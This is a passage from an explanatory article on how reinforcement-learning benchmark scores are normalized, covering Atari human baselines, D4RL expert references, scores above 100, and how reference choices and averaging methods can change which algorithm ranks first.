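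The same study provides rare data on how ordinary people score in these games. Toromanoff and colleagues describe the tester's scores as a "beginner" baseline, but the study's participants scored lower than the tester in all 15 games, six of which are shown in the table. The tester's scores come from the second table of human scores, which current papers use.

| Game | Participants | Tester | Participants, human-normalized |
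|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 109.7 | 160.7 | 63% |
| Freeway | 17.7 | 29.6 | 60% |
| Breakout | 8.4 | 30.5 | 23% |
| Pong | −15.2 | 14.6 | 16% |
| Seaquest | 2,626 | 42,054.7 | 6% |
| Boxing | −2.8 | 12.1 | −24% |

Across the 15 games, the participants' median human-normalized score was about 14%. In Boxing, they did slightly worse than random play.

The 14% figure may understate how well people in general can play relative to the tester, because the participants had at most 15 minutes of practice before the test, compared with the tester's two hours. They also played through a web browser connected to a remote server, which may have slowed their reactions. The averages are uncertain because so few people played each game. In Seaquest, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 331 to 5,397 points.

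Still, the gap is large enough to change how one reads a score below 100%. In Pong, DreamerV3 scored −5.5 points, well ahead of the participants' −15.2, although its 43% counts as below human level. It also beat them in Boxing, by 82.7 points to −2.8, and roughly matched them in Breakout. In Seaquest, it scored 412 points to their 2,626, despite practising for several times as long.

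## Who is the expert in D4RL, and what does a score above 100 mean?

In Atari, a score of 100 always matches a human player's. In D4RL, it matches an "expert" score, which may come from a trained agent, a hand-written controller or an estimate of the highest possible score. No method can score above 100 on some D4RL tasks, but methods already did so on others in the paper that introduced the suite.

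### Four kinds of expert

Fu and colleagues chose the lower reference in the same way for every task. It is the average return, over 100 episodes, of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. For the upper reference, they made a different choice in each group of tasks:

- In the locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), a simulated body learns to run, hop or walk. The expert is an agent that learned online with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm.
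- In Maze2D, a ball has to reach a goal in a maze. In Flow, self-driving cars try to keep traffic moving. The expert is the hand-written controller that collected the data.
- In Adroit, a robot hand hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. The expert is a policy that first copied human demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning.
- In AntMaze, a four-legged robot crosses a maze. In FrankaKitchen, a robot arm handles kitchen objects, and in CARLA the agent drives a car. These tasks have no expert player. Fu and colleagues estimated the maximum possible score and used that.

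*Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (Lyu, Li and Lu, 2022) lists the exact reference scores for the locomotion and Adroit tasks. The other values below marked "about" are approximate because they come from comparing the raw and normalized scores that Fu and colleagues published.

| Task | Return that becomes 0 | Return that becomes 100 | What 100 stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −280.18 | 12,135.0 | SAC agent |
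| Hopper | −20.27 | 3,234.3 | SAC agent |
| Walker2d | 1.63 | 4,592.3 | SAC agent |
| Adroit, pen | 96.26 | 3,076.83 | Improved copy of human demonstrations |
| Adroit, door | −56.51 | 2,880.57 | Improved copy of human demonstrations |
| Adroit, ball | −6.43 | 4,233.88 | Improved copy of human demonstrations |
| Adroit, hammer | −274.86 | 12,794.13 | Improved copy of human demonstrations |
| Maze2D, smallest maze | about 24 | about 162 | Hand-written controller |
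| Flow, ring road | about −165 | about 25 | Hand-written controller |
| Flow, merging lanes | about 119 | about 330 | Hand-written controller |
| AntMaze | 0 | 1 | Maximum |
| FrankaKitchen | 0 | 4 | Maximum |
| CARLA, lane following | about 0 | about 1,020 | Estimated maximum |

All D4RL datasets for the same simulator share the same random and expert reference scores. An agent trained on random HalfCheetah data is therefore compared with the same expert as an agent trained on expert data.

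No single kind of expert would have worked for the whole suite. Fu and colleagues also ran SAC on the other tasks, where it often failed completely. In AntMaze it never reached the goal, so it scored the same as random play. With SAC as the expert there, the formula would divide by a reference range of zero. On Adroit's door-opening task, SAC scored −61.8, slightly worse than random play, which would make the range negative. On the hammer task, it beat random play by only 26 points, so a policy that simply copied good data and earned 16,140.8 points would have a normalized score above 60,000.

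### Ceilings and beatable agents

An AntMaze return is always 0 or 1, so the normalized score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal and can't exceed 100. Similarly, the return in FrankaKitchen counts how many of four tasks the robot completes, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle. The best score Fu and colleagues recorded there, 51, means the robot completed about two of the four on average.

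CARLA's upper reference is only an estimate of the maximum, so a policy could score above 100 if the estimate is too low. The best method in the original comparison scored 32.

In the remaining tasks, 100 is the score of a program that somebody trained or wrote, so a better program can beat it. The locomotion references of 12,135.0, 3,234.3 and 4,592.3 are the returns that Fu and colleagues report from their own SAC experiments, averaged over three training runs with mostly default hyperparameters. "Expert" in the locomotion tasks therefore means the average result of one algorithm in 2020, with little or no tuning for the task.

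Fu and colleagues had good reason to choose online SAC as the expert. It can collect new data as it learns, so they expected it to beat the offline methods in most domains when both had the same amount of data. A score of 100 in HalfCheetah means that an offline method has made up for being unable to collect new data, but the simulated body may still be able to run faster.

The Adroit expert had a similar advantage. It started from human demonstrations but then kept practising. An offline agent trained on the "human" dataset gets only 25 demonstrations per task and no practice. On those datasets, the best scores in 2020 were 4.4 with the hammer, 9.9 with the door and 0.2 with the ball. Because these scores are measured against the expert rather than the people who gave the demonstrations, they are a poor guide to how the agents compare with those people.

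### How methods score above 100

The simplest method in the original comparison was *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the actions in the dataset and ignores the rewards. It scored 111.9 on Hopper's "medium-expert" dataset, half of which comes from an expert and half from a weaker policy, often one whose training stopped early. It also scored 125.6 on the expert data for Adroit's hammer task.

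A policy that only copies its data cannot work out how to improve on it, so the policies that produced the data were probably better than the reference scores suggest. In Hopper, for example, the reference is an average over three training runs, and the expert data may have come from a better-than-average run. The copies may also have left out some of the random variation in the original policies' actions. In either case, a score of 112 or 126 is not evidence that the method found a better strategy than the expert's.

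More recent methods have scored higher in the locomotion tasks. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MF2B, which sorts the recorded episodes by return and learns how to turn weaker behaviour into stronger behaviour. With medium-expert data, it scored 119.7 in Hopper and 117.8 in Walker2d, equivalent to returns of about 3,880 and 5,410. The SAC agents' returns were 3,234 and 4,592. Part of the gain probably comes from favouring the best episodes in the data, whereas the expert's score averages good and bad ones.

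In Maze2D, there is a more specific explanation. The controller that collected the data sets off for a new goal each time it reaches one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that the agent in the dataset never stays in one place. During testing, the goal is fixed, and the agent earns more by staying there.

The ROMI paper shows what difference this makes in the smallest maze. BCQ, a method that keeps its policy close to the data, reached the goal but then kept drifting in and out of the rewarded area, and scored 41. The paper's own method, ROMI, learns a model that works backwards from a place in the maze to the steps that could have led there, and uses it to create extra training data. The resulting policy stayed near the goal and scored 139.5, a return of roughly 216 against the controller's 162. If the controller's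 reference score includes time spent moving away from the goal, as its behaviour in the data suggests, then ROMI passed 100 by staying near the goal, which the controller was not trying to do.

The highest score in the original paper was 196, which a method called AlgaeDICE achieved in Flow, on a traffic task where lanes merge. Another method scored 146 there after learning only from cars that accelerated at random. The expert in Flow is a controller that follows the intelligent driver model, a set of equations that imitates how people drive. The task is to keep traffic moving as well as possible, and human-like driving may be a poor way to do that.

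On the ring road, by contrast, the highest score was 103.5, so the same controller was much harder to beat there. AlgaeDICE's result also shows that a very high score can be poor evidence of how well a method works in general, because AlgaeDICE scored 10 or less on every task outside Flow.

### Averaging different kinds of 100

Fu and colleagues summarized their results by averaging the normalized scores over all tasks. Later papers usually average over part of the suite. Either average may combine success rates with scores measured against trained agents and hand-written controllers.

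ROMI's results in the two maze domains show the problem. Wang, Li and colleagues tested it, in combination with BCQ, on six Maze2D tasks and six AntMaze tasks. It averaged 105 on Maze2D, which means it was slightly better than a hand-written controller at moving a ball. It averaged 42 on AntMaze, which means it failed in more than half of its attempts with the four-legged robot. The average of all 12 scores is 74, but this does not mean that ROMI reached 74% of expert level.

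An average can mislead even when every task uses the same kind of expert. MF2B averages 90.9 over nine locomotion tasks, all with SAC as the expert, but its average is 62 for HalfCheetah, 102 for Walker2d and 108 for Hopper. SAC's score is not equally hard to match with all three bodies. Even with medium-expert data, which lets the agent learn from an expert for each body, MF2B scored 95 in HalfCheetah and 120 in Hopper.

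The choice of tasks also affects the average score. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports that most later evaluations leave out Flow and CARLA. In the original results, Flow produced the highest scores and CARLA some of the lowest. An average over the remaining tasks is not comparable with one over the whole suite, even though both use the same formula and reference scores.

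### When the expert is the dataset

Omi and colleagues, who compared ten methods on 114 datasets, used a different definition of the expert. Most of their datasets come from Minari, a maintained collection that has partly replaced D4RL. Minari supplies reference scores only for the datasets that it took over from D4RL, so the researchers needed a rule that would work for all of them. They defined the expert as whatever produced the dataset, and took the average return of the recorded episodes as its score:

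**normalized score = 100 × (agent's return − random play) / (average return in the dataset − random play)**

They estimated the random score from 100 episodes in each environment, much as Fu and colleagues did. Only the upper reference follows a new rule, but this can completely change a result.

Suppose an agent learns HalfCheetah from a dataset with an average return of 4,800 per episode and achieves a return of 6,000. On D4RL's scale, its score is (6,000 + 280.18) / (12,135 + 280.18), or 51%. If we instead treat the dataset as the expert, the score is (6,000 + 280.18) / (4,800 + 280.18), or 124%. The same behaviour therefore counts as about half the expert's skill or as clearly better than the expert, depending on how we define the expert.

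A third result is possible if the dataset is a mixture. Suppose that half of the episodes average 4,800 and the other half average 12,135:

| Expert | Expert's return | Score for a return of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL's SAC agent | 12,135 | 51 |
| Dataset of medium quality | 4,800 | 124 |
| Half medium, half expert data | 8,467.5 | 72 |

In the mixed dataset, the "expert" return lies between the returns of the two policies that produced the data and does not correspond to any actual policy.

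D4RL's fixed reference measures how well the simulated body runs, whatever data the agent learned from, so it can be used to compare an agent that learned from poor data with one that learned from good data. Comparing an agent's score with the dataset average shows whether it did better than its examples. That is often the practical question in offline learning, where a hospital or a factory may have records of what people did and want a policy that improves on them. The dataset average also works for data from human demonstrators, for which there may be no trained agent to serve as the expert.

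D4RL's scale can hide this kind of improvement. MF2B scored 46.7 on HalfCheetah's medium dataset, which looks like a failure next to its scores above 100 on Hopper. If the HalfCheetah dataset averaged 4,800, as in the example, the same result would be 114 on the other scale.

When the dataset average serves as the expert score, poor data makes the expert easy to beat. In the extreme case, a dataset of random behaviour has an average return close to that of random play, so the reference range is almost zero and a small improvement produces a very large score. Omi and colleagues excluded some datasets with almost no reward from their analyses, which left 109 of the 114.

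The definition also affects one of their summary measures, the *optimality gap*. This is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, here the expert's level, with no credit for exceeding it. A method that matched the average of its data in every task would therefore have a gap of zero, however poor the data was.

Changing the reference scores can't change which method comes first on a single dataset, just as it can't in a single Atari game, but it does change how much each dataset counts in an average.

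### Upper references in other suites

A score of 100 also has several meanings in research that trains simulated robots online. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 283 tasks from five suites and used a different convention for each suite they normalized. For the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies to control, they divided every return by 1,000. This is the upper limit, because an episode lasts 1,000 steps and an agent can earn at most 1 point per step. An agent may be unable to reach it if its body starts on the ground, since it needs time to stand up before it can earn full rewards.

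For HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid walks and handles objects, the same researchers divided the return by each task's "success score", the return at which the task counts as solved. An agent could score above 100 because this threshold is not necessarily the maximum return. For Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, they used the percentage of successful attempts.

None of these conventions uses a human player's score or a separate random-play score as a reference. Dividing a return by 1,000 sets the lower reference at zero, even if a random agent would earn more.

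Other researchers also use a trained agent as the expert, but a different one from D4RL's. In *ANO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a new training method on six locomotion tasks, including HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and reported an "expert-normalized score". Their expert is an agent trained with TD3, another online algorithm, but a reader who knows D4RL might assume it was trained with SAC. A score of 100 in HalfCheetah can therefore stand for different returns in different papers.

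The choice affects their headline figures. On a scale where the expert's level is 1, their method had a median of 1.0079 and was the only one of the five main methods above 1. The next best had 0.978. If the TD3 agent's lead over the lower reference had been 1% larger in every task, no method would have had a median above 1, though the methods would have ranked in the same order.

The origin of such reference scores is not always obvious, even to researchers who use them. In their AI-use statement, Zhang and colleagues say they used AI-assisted search to find reference data, including the source of their normalization constants.

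Some results do not need an expert for comparison. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent should choose which past experiences to learn from. Much of its evidence comes from direct comparisons with the usual approach, which picks experiences uniformly at random. On 20 HumanoidBench tasks, for example, favouring recent experiences improved a measure of learning speed by up to 12.9%. This improvement shows which approach learns faster, but not whether either agent is good at the task.

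### Is D4RL saturated?

A benchmark is *saturated* when methods score so high that it no longer distinguishes good methods from better ones. Parts of D4RL became saturated early. The table shows the best offline scores in the original paper, the best in Wang, Li and colleagues' comparison a year later, and MF2B's scores in 2026. Some of the differences may come from changes to the datasets between versions.

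| Task and dataset | Best in 2020 paper | Best in 2021 paper | MF2B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 111.4 | 119.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 111.0 | 111.2 | 117.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.7 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 26.7 | 109.7 | 96.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 46.3 | 69.5 | 46.7 |

The "medium-replay" data contains everything an agent experienced while training to a medium level of skill. The best Walker2d score on this data quadrupled within a year. Scores on the medium-expert data for Hopper and Walker2d had much less room to improve, because the first methods had already passed 110.

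MF2B's results show that such tasks can reveal little about a method. Lu, Yang and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time to find out which ones mattered. In Hopper with medium-expert data, all four weakened versions scored at least 115, compared with 119.7 for the full method. With medium data, they scored between 77 and 93, compared with 101. A researcher who tested only on medium-expert data might conclude that none of the components was very important.

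A score above 100 does not prove that a task is saturated, however. Nobody has established the highest possible return in Hopper, so 120 may be close to the limit or far below it. A low score also does not prove that there is room to improve. HalfCheetah's medium dataset comes from a partly trained agent and may not contain enough information for any method to reach the SAC agent's level. Still, the best score in the 2021 comparison, 69.5, suggests that a method can get well beyond 47.

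Saturation is easier to judge on tasks where 100 is a true maximum. In the largest AntMaze mazes, the best method in the original paper reached the goal in about 16% of attempts. ROMI raised this to 41% on one of the two datasets, so those tasks were not saturated in 2021.

Omi and colleagues describe several suites newer than D4RL. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues created D5RL as a successor because methods had saturated the original tasks. It has more realistic robots, and its data comes from scripts, people operating robots remotely and undirected play. OGBench, by Seohong Park and colleagues, has 85 datasets in eight types of environment. Its agents have to reach whatever goal they are given, which often means combining parts of different recorded episodes or planning over a long time. V-D4RL keeps tasks like those in D4RL but gives the agent images instead of exact measurements of the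 body's position.

New suites do not necessarily stay difficult. Omi and colleagues left some Minari environments out of their study because every method they tried easily solved the standard datasets.

Researchers still use D4RL, although nobody actively maintains its original code. MF2B's developers used it in 2026, as did Kim and Oh (2026) in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a method that learns from longer stretches of the recorded episodes. As with Atari, years of published scores make D4RL convenient for comparison, even if its expert is no longer hard to beat.

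## Can the choice of reference points change which algorithm wins?

The choice of reference points can change which algorithm wins, unless one algorithm does at least as well as the other on every task. The reference points determine how much each task counts in the average, so two researchers can normalize the same raw scores against different players and get different winners.

### Why the reference range acts as a weight

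Suppose algorithms A and B have average returns *a* and *b* on a task. Their normalized scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are:

A: (*a* − lower reference) / reference range

B: (*b* − lower reference) / reference range

Subtracting B's score from A's cancels the lower reference in the numerator, which leaves (*a* − *b*) / reference range. Averaging over all tasks gives the main result:

**A's mean − B's mean = the average over tasks of (raw difference / reference range)**

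Each task's weight is therefore one divided by its reference range. If the range is half as large, the task counts twice as much.

The lower reference affects this comparison only by changing the range. In Crazy Climber, for example, replacing the usual random score of 10,780 with Bellemare and colleagues' 2,335 widens the range from about 25,000 points to 33,500 and reduces the game's weight by a quarter. In Atlantis, using their random score would put random play above the human score and make the range negative, as in Video Pinball with human starts.

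If algorithm A does at least as well as algorithm B on every task, A can't have the lower mean as long as the ranges are positive. Aitchison and colleagues prove this for any weighted sum without negative weights. Multiplying all the ranges by the same positive number also leaves the order unchanged. But if A and B each win at least one task, some ranges will put A ahead and others will put B ahead, because a task with a small enough range outweighs all the others. In practice, the winner changes only if realistic reference players differ enough to produce such ranges.

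### Two games with two possible winners

If agent A scores a perfect 21 in Pong and 100 in Breakout, while agent B scores −10 in Pong and 200 in Breakout, then A is 31 points better in Pong and B is 100 points better in Breakout.

With the usual human reference scores, the gap between the random and human scores is 35.3 points in Pong and 28.8 in Breakout. Algorithm A's normalized scores are 1.18 in Pong and 3.41 in Breakout, for a mean of 2.30. Algorithm B's are 0.30 and 6.89, for a mean of 3.59, so B wins.

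The upper reference could instead be a much stronger player, such as UCT, a planning program that Bellemare and colleagues tested. UCT uses the emulator to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. It took about 15 seconds to choose each action and scored 21 in Pong and 364.4 in Breakout. With random play still normalized to 0, the ranges become 41.7 and 362.7. A's mean is now 0.64 and B's is 0.40, so A wins.

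The table adds a third reference, the average scores of the online participants in the HackAtari study described earlier. The last two columns show the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from the upper reference, with no credit for scores above it.

| Upper reference | Pong | Breakout | A's mean | B's mean | A's gap | B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | −15.2 | 8.4 | 11.13 | 15.77 | 0 | 0 |
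| Human tester | 14.6 | 30.5 | 2.30 | 3.59 | 0 | 0.35 |
| UCT planner | 21.0 | 364.4 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

With only two games, the ratio of their ranges determines which agent has the higher mean. A wins if Breakout's range is more than 100/31, or about 3.2, times Pong's. The ratio is 0.8 with the human tester as the reference, so A loses, and 8.7 with the planner, so A wins. If the Pong reference is a perfect 21, A wins with any Breakout reference above about 136.

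The human tester scored close to the maximum in Pong but far below what a program can achieve in Breakout, so human normalization gives Breakout a lot of weight. In general, it favours agents that do well in games where the tester scored little more than random play. We can't determine from the raw scores whether 100 points in Breakout are worth more than 31 in Pong.

### The method that won because of Zaxxon

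Something similar happened in the paper that introduced the Atari benchmark. Bellemare and colleagues trained one learning algorithm on 55 games with five different ways of describing the game to it. One of these, BASS, recorded which colours appeared in each part of the screen and which appeared together. Another, LSH, used random projections to give similar screens similar descriptions. The researchers tried three ways of normalizing the results:

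- **Against random play.** They divided each score by the size of the random player's average score. In Freeway, random play scores almost nothing, so agents with 10 to 20 points had normalized scores in the thousands.
- **Against a set of simple agents.** They set the worst of 37 simple agents at 0 and the best at 1. One of the 37 acted at random, 18 repeated a single action, and 18 repeated one action 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random.
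- **Against each other.** They set the worst of the five methods at 0 in each game and the best at 1.

With the simple agents as references, LSH had by far the highest mean. Bellemare and colleagues attribute this entirely to the shooting game Zaxxon, where the best simple agent scored 2 points, BASS 2,069 and LSH 3,365. Dividing by a range of 2 gives LSH about 1,683 and BASS 1,035, on a scale where the best simple agent scores 1. That one game adds about 12 to LSH's lead over BASS in a 55-game mean. Yet LSH did significantly better than BASS in only 17 games and significantly worse in 36.

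Normalizing with human references reverses the result. Aitchison and colleagues' table provides usable human and random scores for 50 of the 55 games; four of the others are not on the standard list, and the Skiing scores are on a different scale. Over these 50 games, BASS's mean is 14 percentage points higher than LSH's. The reference range in Zaxxon is about 9,100 points instead of 2, so LSH's advantage in that game is only 14 percentage points, which adds 0.3 percentage points to its mean.

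But the new average also has an outlier. In Double Dunk, where the human range is 2.15 points, BASS outscored LSH by 8.5 points, or 395 percentage points. This accounts for more than half of BASS's overall lead, but BASS still leads by 6 percentage points without it, so the reversal doesn't depend on that game.

A set of simple agents can also fail to produce a usable range. In Venture, the best of the 37 agents scored zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

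### Do medians and other averages solve the problem?

The rule that each task's weight is one over its range applies to the mean. The median and the optimality gap respond differently to a change of reference, and so do two other summaries:

- The **interquartile mean (IQM)** leaves out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues, who recommend it, pool the scores from every run on every task before doing this.
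- A **score distribution** is a curve that shows, for each possible normalized score, what fraction of runs exceeded it.

The six DreamerV3 scores in the table near the start of this article show the differences. Suppose we replace one game's human score with its value in the older table of human scores and change nothing else. With six scores, the median is the average of the middle two, and the IQM here leaves out the highest and the lowest.

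| Human scores used | Mean | Median | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer table for all six games | 150% | 34% | 53% | 55% |
| Older table for Boxing only | 363% | 34% | 53% | 55% |
| Older table for Pong only | 151% | 37% | 55% | 54% |

The change in Boxing more than doubles the mean but doesn't affect the other measures, because Boxing already had the highest score and was well above the target. The change in Pong, which ranks in the middle, slightly changes all four measures.

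The median and the IQM both protect against extreme ranges. Agarwal and colleagues point out that zeros on nearly half the tasks would sharply lower the IQM but might not change the median. The choice of references still matters with either measure, since a new reference can move a game into or out of the middle of the sorted scores.

Medians are also harder to compare than means. The difference between two algorithms' means is the average of their differences on each game, but their medians usually come from different games. The gap between the medians may therefore not correspond to a difference in any one game.

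The optimality gap depends on how good the upper reference is. With the human tester as the reference, agent A in the earlier example has a gap of zero and B has a gap of 0.35, although B has the higher mean. With the online participants as the reference, both agents have a gap of zero, so the measure can't distinguish them. Ignoring scores above the reference makes sense if the goal is to reach a certain standard and exceeding it has little value, but less sense if the reference is an arbitrary player whom most agents beat.

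A score distribution shows the effect of some of these choices by plotting the fraction of runs that beat each normalized score. The curve's value at 0 is the fraction that beat the lower reference, and its value at 1 is the fraction that beat the upper reference, so each of these values depends on only one of the two references. The median is the score at which the curve crosses 50%. If no scores are negative, the mean is the area under the curve.

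If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, it has the higher mean, median and IQM for that set of references. But the curves usually cross. Agarwal and colleagues compared Rainbow with IQN, another descendant of DQN, and found that IQN did better at normalized scores of 2 or more but worse below that. A researcher might therefore prefer Rainbow for reaching human level and IQN for getting very high scores.

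The choice of measure also changed how algorithms ranked in their wider comparison on 55 Atari games. Recent algorithms often had a higher median or IQM than older ones but a worse optimality gap, which suggests that they had improved in games they already played well and fallen behind in games where they scored below human level.

### Scaling the algorithms against each other

One way to normalize scores without outside reference players is to give the worst algorithm in the comparison 0 on each game and the best 1. No single game can then dominate the mean, because two algorithms' scores on a game can differ by at most 1. When Bellemare and colleagues used this method, LSH's very large lead disappeared.

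But the result doesn't measure how good the algorithms are. BASS got a perfect 1 in Venture for scoring 66 points, far below human level. Under this scoring, the comparison between two algorithms also depends on which others the researchers include.

Agents A and B from the earlier example tie on this scale, since each wins one game. Suppose we add a third agent, C, that scores −21 in Pong and 150 in Breakout. In Pong, A gets 1 and B gets 0.26, because C now has the lowest score. In Breakout, A and B still get 0 and 1. B therefore wins, with a mean of 0.63 to A's 0.50.

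If the third agent instead scores 0 in both Pong and Breakout, A's normalized scores are 1 in Pong and 0.5 in Breakout, and B's are 0 and 1. A now wins with a mean of 0.75 to B's 0.50. The third agent's scores therefore determine whether A or B wins, even though it comes last in both cases.

Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) make a similar objection in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Adding a terrible algorithm, such as one that always chooses the same action, can push all the other scores towards 1 and make a task look easy.

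They also warn against dividing each algorithm's score by that of a chosen rival and averaging the ratios. The choice of rival can produce an arbitrary ranking, because a task on which the rival scored very little gets a very large weight.

Agarwal and colleagues found a practical example in Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Papers often divide Procgen scores by PPO's, because many of the methods they test are modified versions of PPO. The ratios show how much each method improves on PPO, but a few games with very high ratios largely determine the mean.

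### What happens if we use logarithms?

Averaging scores with the *geometric mean* removes the upper reference from the comparison. The geometric mean of *n* scores is the *n*th root of their product.

When we divide A's geometric mean by B's, the reference ranges cancel because the same ranges appear in both. In the Pong and Breakout example, A gains 41.7 and 98.3 points over random play, and B gains 10.7 and 198.3. A's geometric mean is about 1.39 times B's whether the upper reference is the human tester, the planner or any other player.

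The lower reference matters more with a geometric mean, however. If an agent only matches random play in one game, its normalized score there is zero, which makes its geometric mean over all games zero. If it does worse than random play, its score is negative and the geometric mean may be meaningless.

Aitchison and colleagues use a related method that can handle these cases. They express the normalized score as a percentage, replace negative scores with zero, add 1 and take the logarithm:

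**log score = log₁₀(1 + normalized score)**

With human references, A's average log score is 2.31 and B's is 2.17. With the planner as the upper reference, the averages are 1.73 and 1.59. A wins both times by almost the same margin. For scores well above 1%, adding 1 before taking the logarithm makes little difference, so the ranges nearly cancel when the two algorithms are compared. The ranges matter more for scores close to zero, where the logarithm is nearly proportional to the normalized score.

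Using logarithms also changes how much each improvement counts. A rise from 1% to 3% of human performance doubles the number inside the logarithm, and so does a rise from 99% to 199%, so both add the same amount to the average. This keeps a few huge scores from dominating, but it also gives a lot of weight to tiny improvements in games the agent plays very badly. Negative scores become zero, so an agent that plays far worse than chance gets the same log score as one that acts at random.

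### Percentiles of other algorithms' runs

The methods so far assume that we can measure progress in points, or in multiples of points. Jordan and colleagues question this because earning another point can get harder or easier as an agent improves. For example, going from 0.80 to 0.89 may be much easier than going from 0.90 to 0.99.

One proposed measure, the *performance percentile*, is the fraction of a reference algorithm's training runs that end at or below a given score. Suppose 90% of those runs end with a score of 50 or less, and 95% with 60 or less. A score of 50 then becomes 0.90, and a score of 60 becomes 0.95. Multiplying every score by 1,000, or cubing every score, would leave these percentiles unchanged.

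An earlier version of the idea used randomly chosen policies as the reference. Most random policies are so poor that nearly every trained agent would score close to 1. Jordan and colleagues therefore use the runs of the algorithms being compared as the reference.

The researchers still have to decide which algorithm should be the reference and how much each task should count, and they use a two-player game to do both. One player chooses an algorithm to get the highest percentile, and the opponent chooses a task and a reference algorithm to make that percentile as low as possible. The researchers calculate the game's equilibrium and weight each pairing of task and reference algorithm by how often the opponent chooses it there. This is meant to stop an algorithm from gaining an advantage because the suite contains many versions of a task that suits it. Their suite of 15 simple tasks, for example,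 includes four versions of a pinball problem.

The researchers tested 11 versions of five algorithms, with 10,000 training runs of each version on each task. Two versions that set their learning rates automatically had average percentiles of 0.46 and 0.44. The next best had 0.16, and PPO came last with 0.05. These results measure how well the algorithms work without tuning, because they chose most hyperparameters at random.

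Even with 10,000 runs, the most cautious confidence intervals could not separate the other nine versions. Few research groups could do even a small fraction of that number on Atari. The percentiles also depend on which algorithms are included, so adding a new one can change the scores of the others. Unlike a human-normalized score, a percentile of 0.46 doesn't show whether an agent plays well by any outside standard.

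### Counting wins, ranks and votes

A simpler approach is to count how many tasks each algorithm wins. This needs no reference scores, since the order within a task is the same however we normalize it. Bellemare and colleagues compared each pair of methods in this way, counting only statistically significant differences:

| Pair | Games won by the first | Games won by the second |
|---|---|---|
| BASS and RAM | 29 | 20 |
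| BASS and Basic | 32 | 18 |
| BASS and LSH | 36 | 17 |
| RAM and Basic | 25 | 22 |
| RAM and LSH | 36 | 15 |
| Basic and LSH | 34 | 18 |

RAM reads the console's memory instead of the screen, and Basic is a simpler version of BASS. The fifth method, DISCO, tries to detect objects and lost to all the others. Counting each game as one vote gives a clear order: BASS, RAM, Basic, LSH and DISCO. LSH is next to last in this ranking, although it came first by a wide margin when the researchers averaged scores relative to the simple agents.

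Different ways of counting wins can still favor different algorithms. LSH had the highest score of all methods, including the simple agents, in eight games, and Basic did in six. But when the two are compared directly, Basic beat LSH in nearly twice as many games as it lost.

Majority votes across tasks can also leave no overall winner. With three tasks and three algorithms, A may beat B on two tasks, B may beat C on two, and C may beat A on two.

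Averaging each algorithm's rank across tasks always produces an order, apart from ties, but that order can depend on which other algorithms are included. Suppose A beats B on three tasks out of five. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A wins. If C is added, and comes last on the three tasks that A wins and between B and A on the other two, A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B wins. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from voting theory, shows that no method of combining rankings avoids all such problems unless a single voter, which here would be a task, determines the result.

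All these methods also ignore the size of a win. Jordan and colleagues give the example of one algorithm that always scores 1.00 and another that always scores 0.99. The first wins every time, although the difference may not matter. The same limitation applies to the *probability of improvement*, which is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another, averaged over all tasks. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside measures such as the IQM, which take the size of the difference into account.

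### Choosing the weights openly

Researchers can also choose each task's weight directly. The simplest case is leaving a task out, which gives it a weight of zero.

Aitchison and colleagues looked for five Atari games that could stand in for the full set of 57. They collected published results for 62 algorithms and tested every possible group of five games. For each group, they fitted a formula that predicts an algorithm's overall median from its log scores in those five games. The best group, which they named Atari-5, has these weights:

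| Game | Weight |
|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 0.38 |
| Name This Game | 0.31 |
| Phoenix | 0.12 |
| Q*bert | 0.08 |
| Double Dunk | 0.07 |

Atari-5's estimates are typically within about 10% of the true median, while the best formula based on the seven games in the original DQN paper has a typical error of 39%. Pong alone is a poor predictor, probably because most algorithms score close to its maximum.

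These weights reflect how much each game helps predict the median, not how important the game is. Atari-5 is a poor guide to performance on games in which rewards are hard to find, and Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing those separately. Because Atari-5 is designed to predict the median human-normalized score, any flaws in the human reference scores affect it too.

Changing the weights can affect a ranking. When Aitchison and colleagues applied Atari-5 to the results of a later paper, it ranked Rainbow first and the paper's new method second, as the full median had, but it reversed the order of the other two algorithms. IQN's true median was 129% and C51's was 109%, while the Atari-5 estimates were 95% and 96% respectively.

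*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) weights its games by difficulty. It tests AI agents based on large language models on 20 new text games whose rules the agents have to discover. After normalizing the scores, it gives each of the five hardest games three times the weight of each of the other 15, so the hard games make up half the total weight. Readers can see this choice and disagree with it, which is much harder when the weights come from a table of old reference scores. The reference ranges still affect the total, because the extra weight multiplies a score already divided by the range.

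Their results also show that the winner can depend on which part of an agent's performance we measure. The agents and the human players attempted each game several times. The table compares the best human record for each game with three AI agents that used the same software for playing the games:

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Improvement from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
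| Best human record | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
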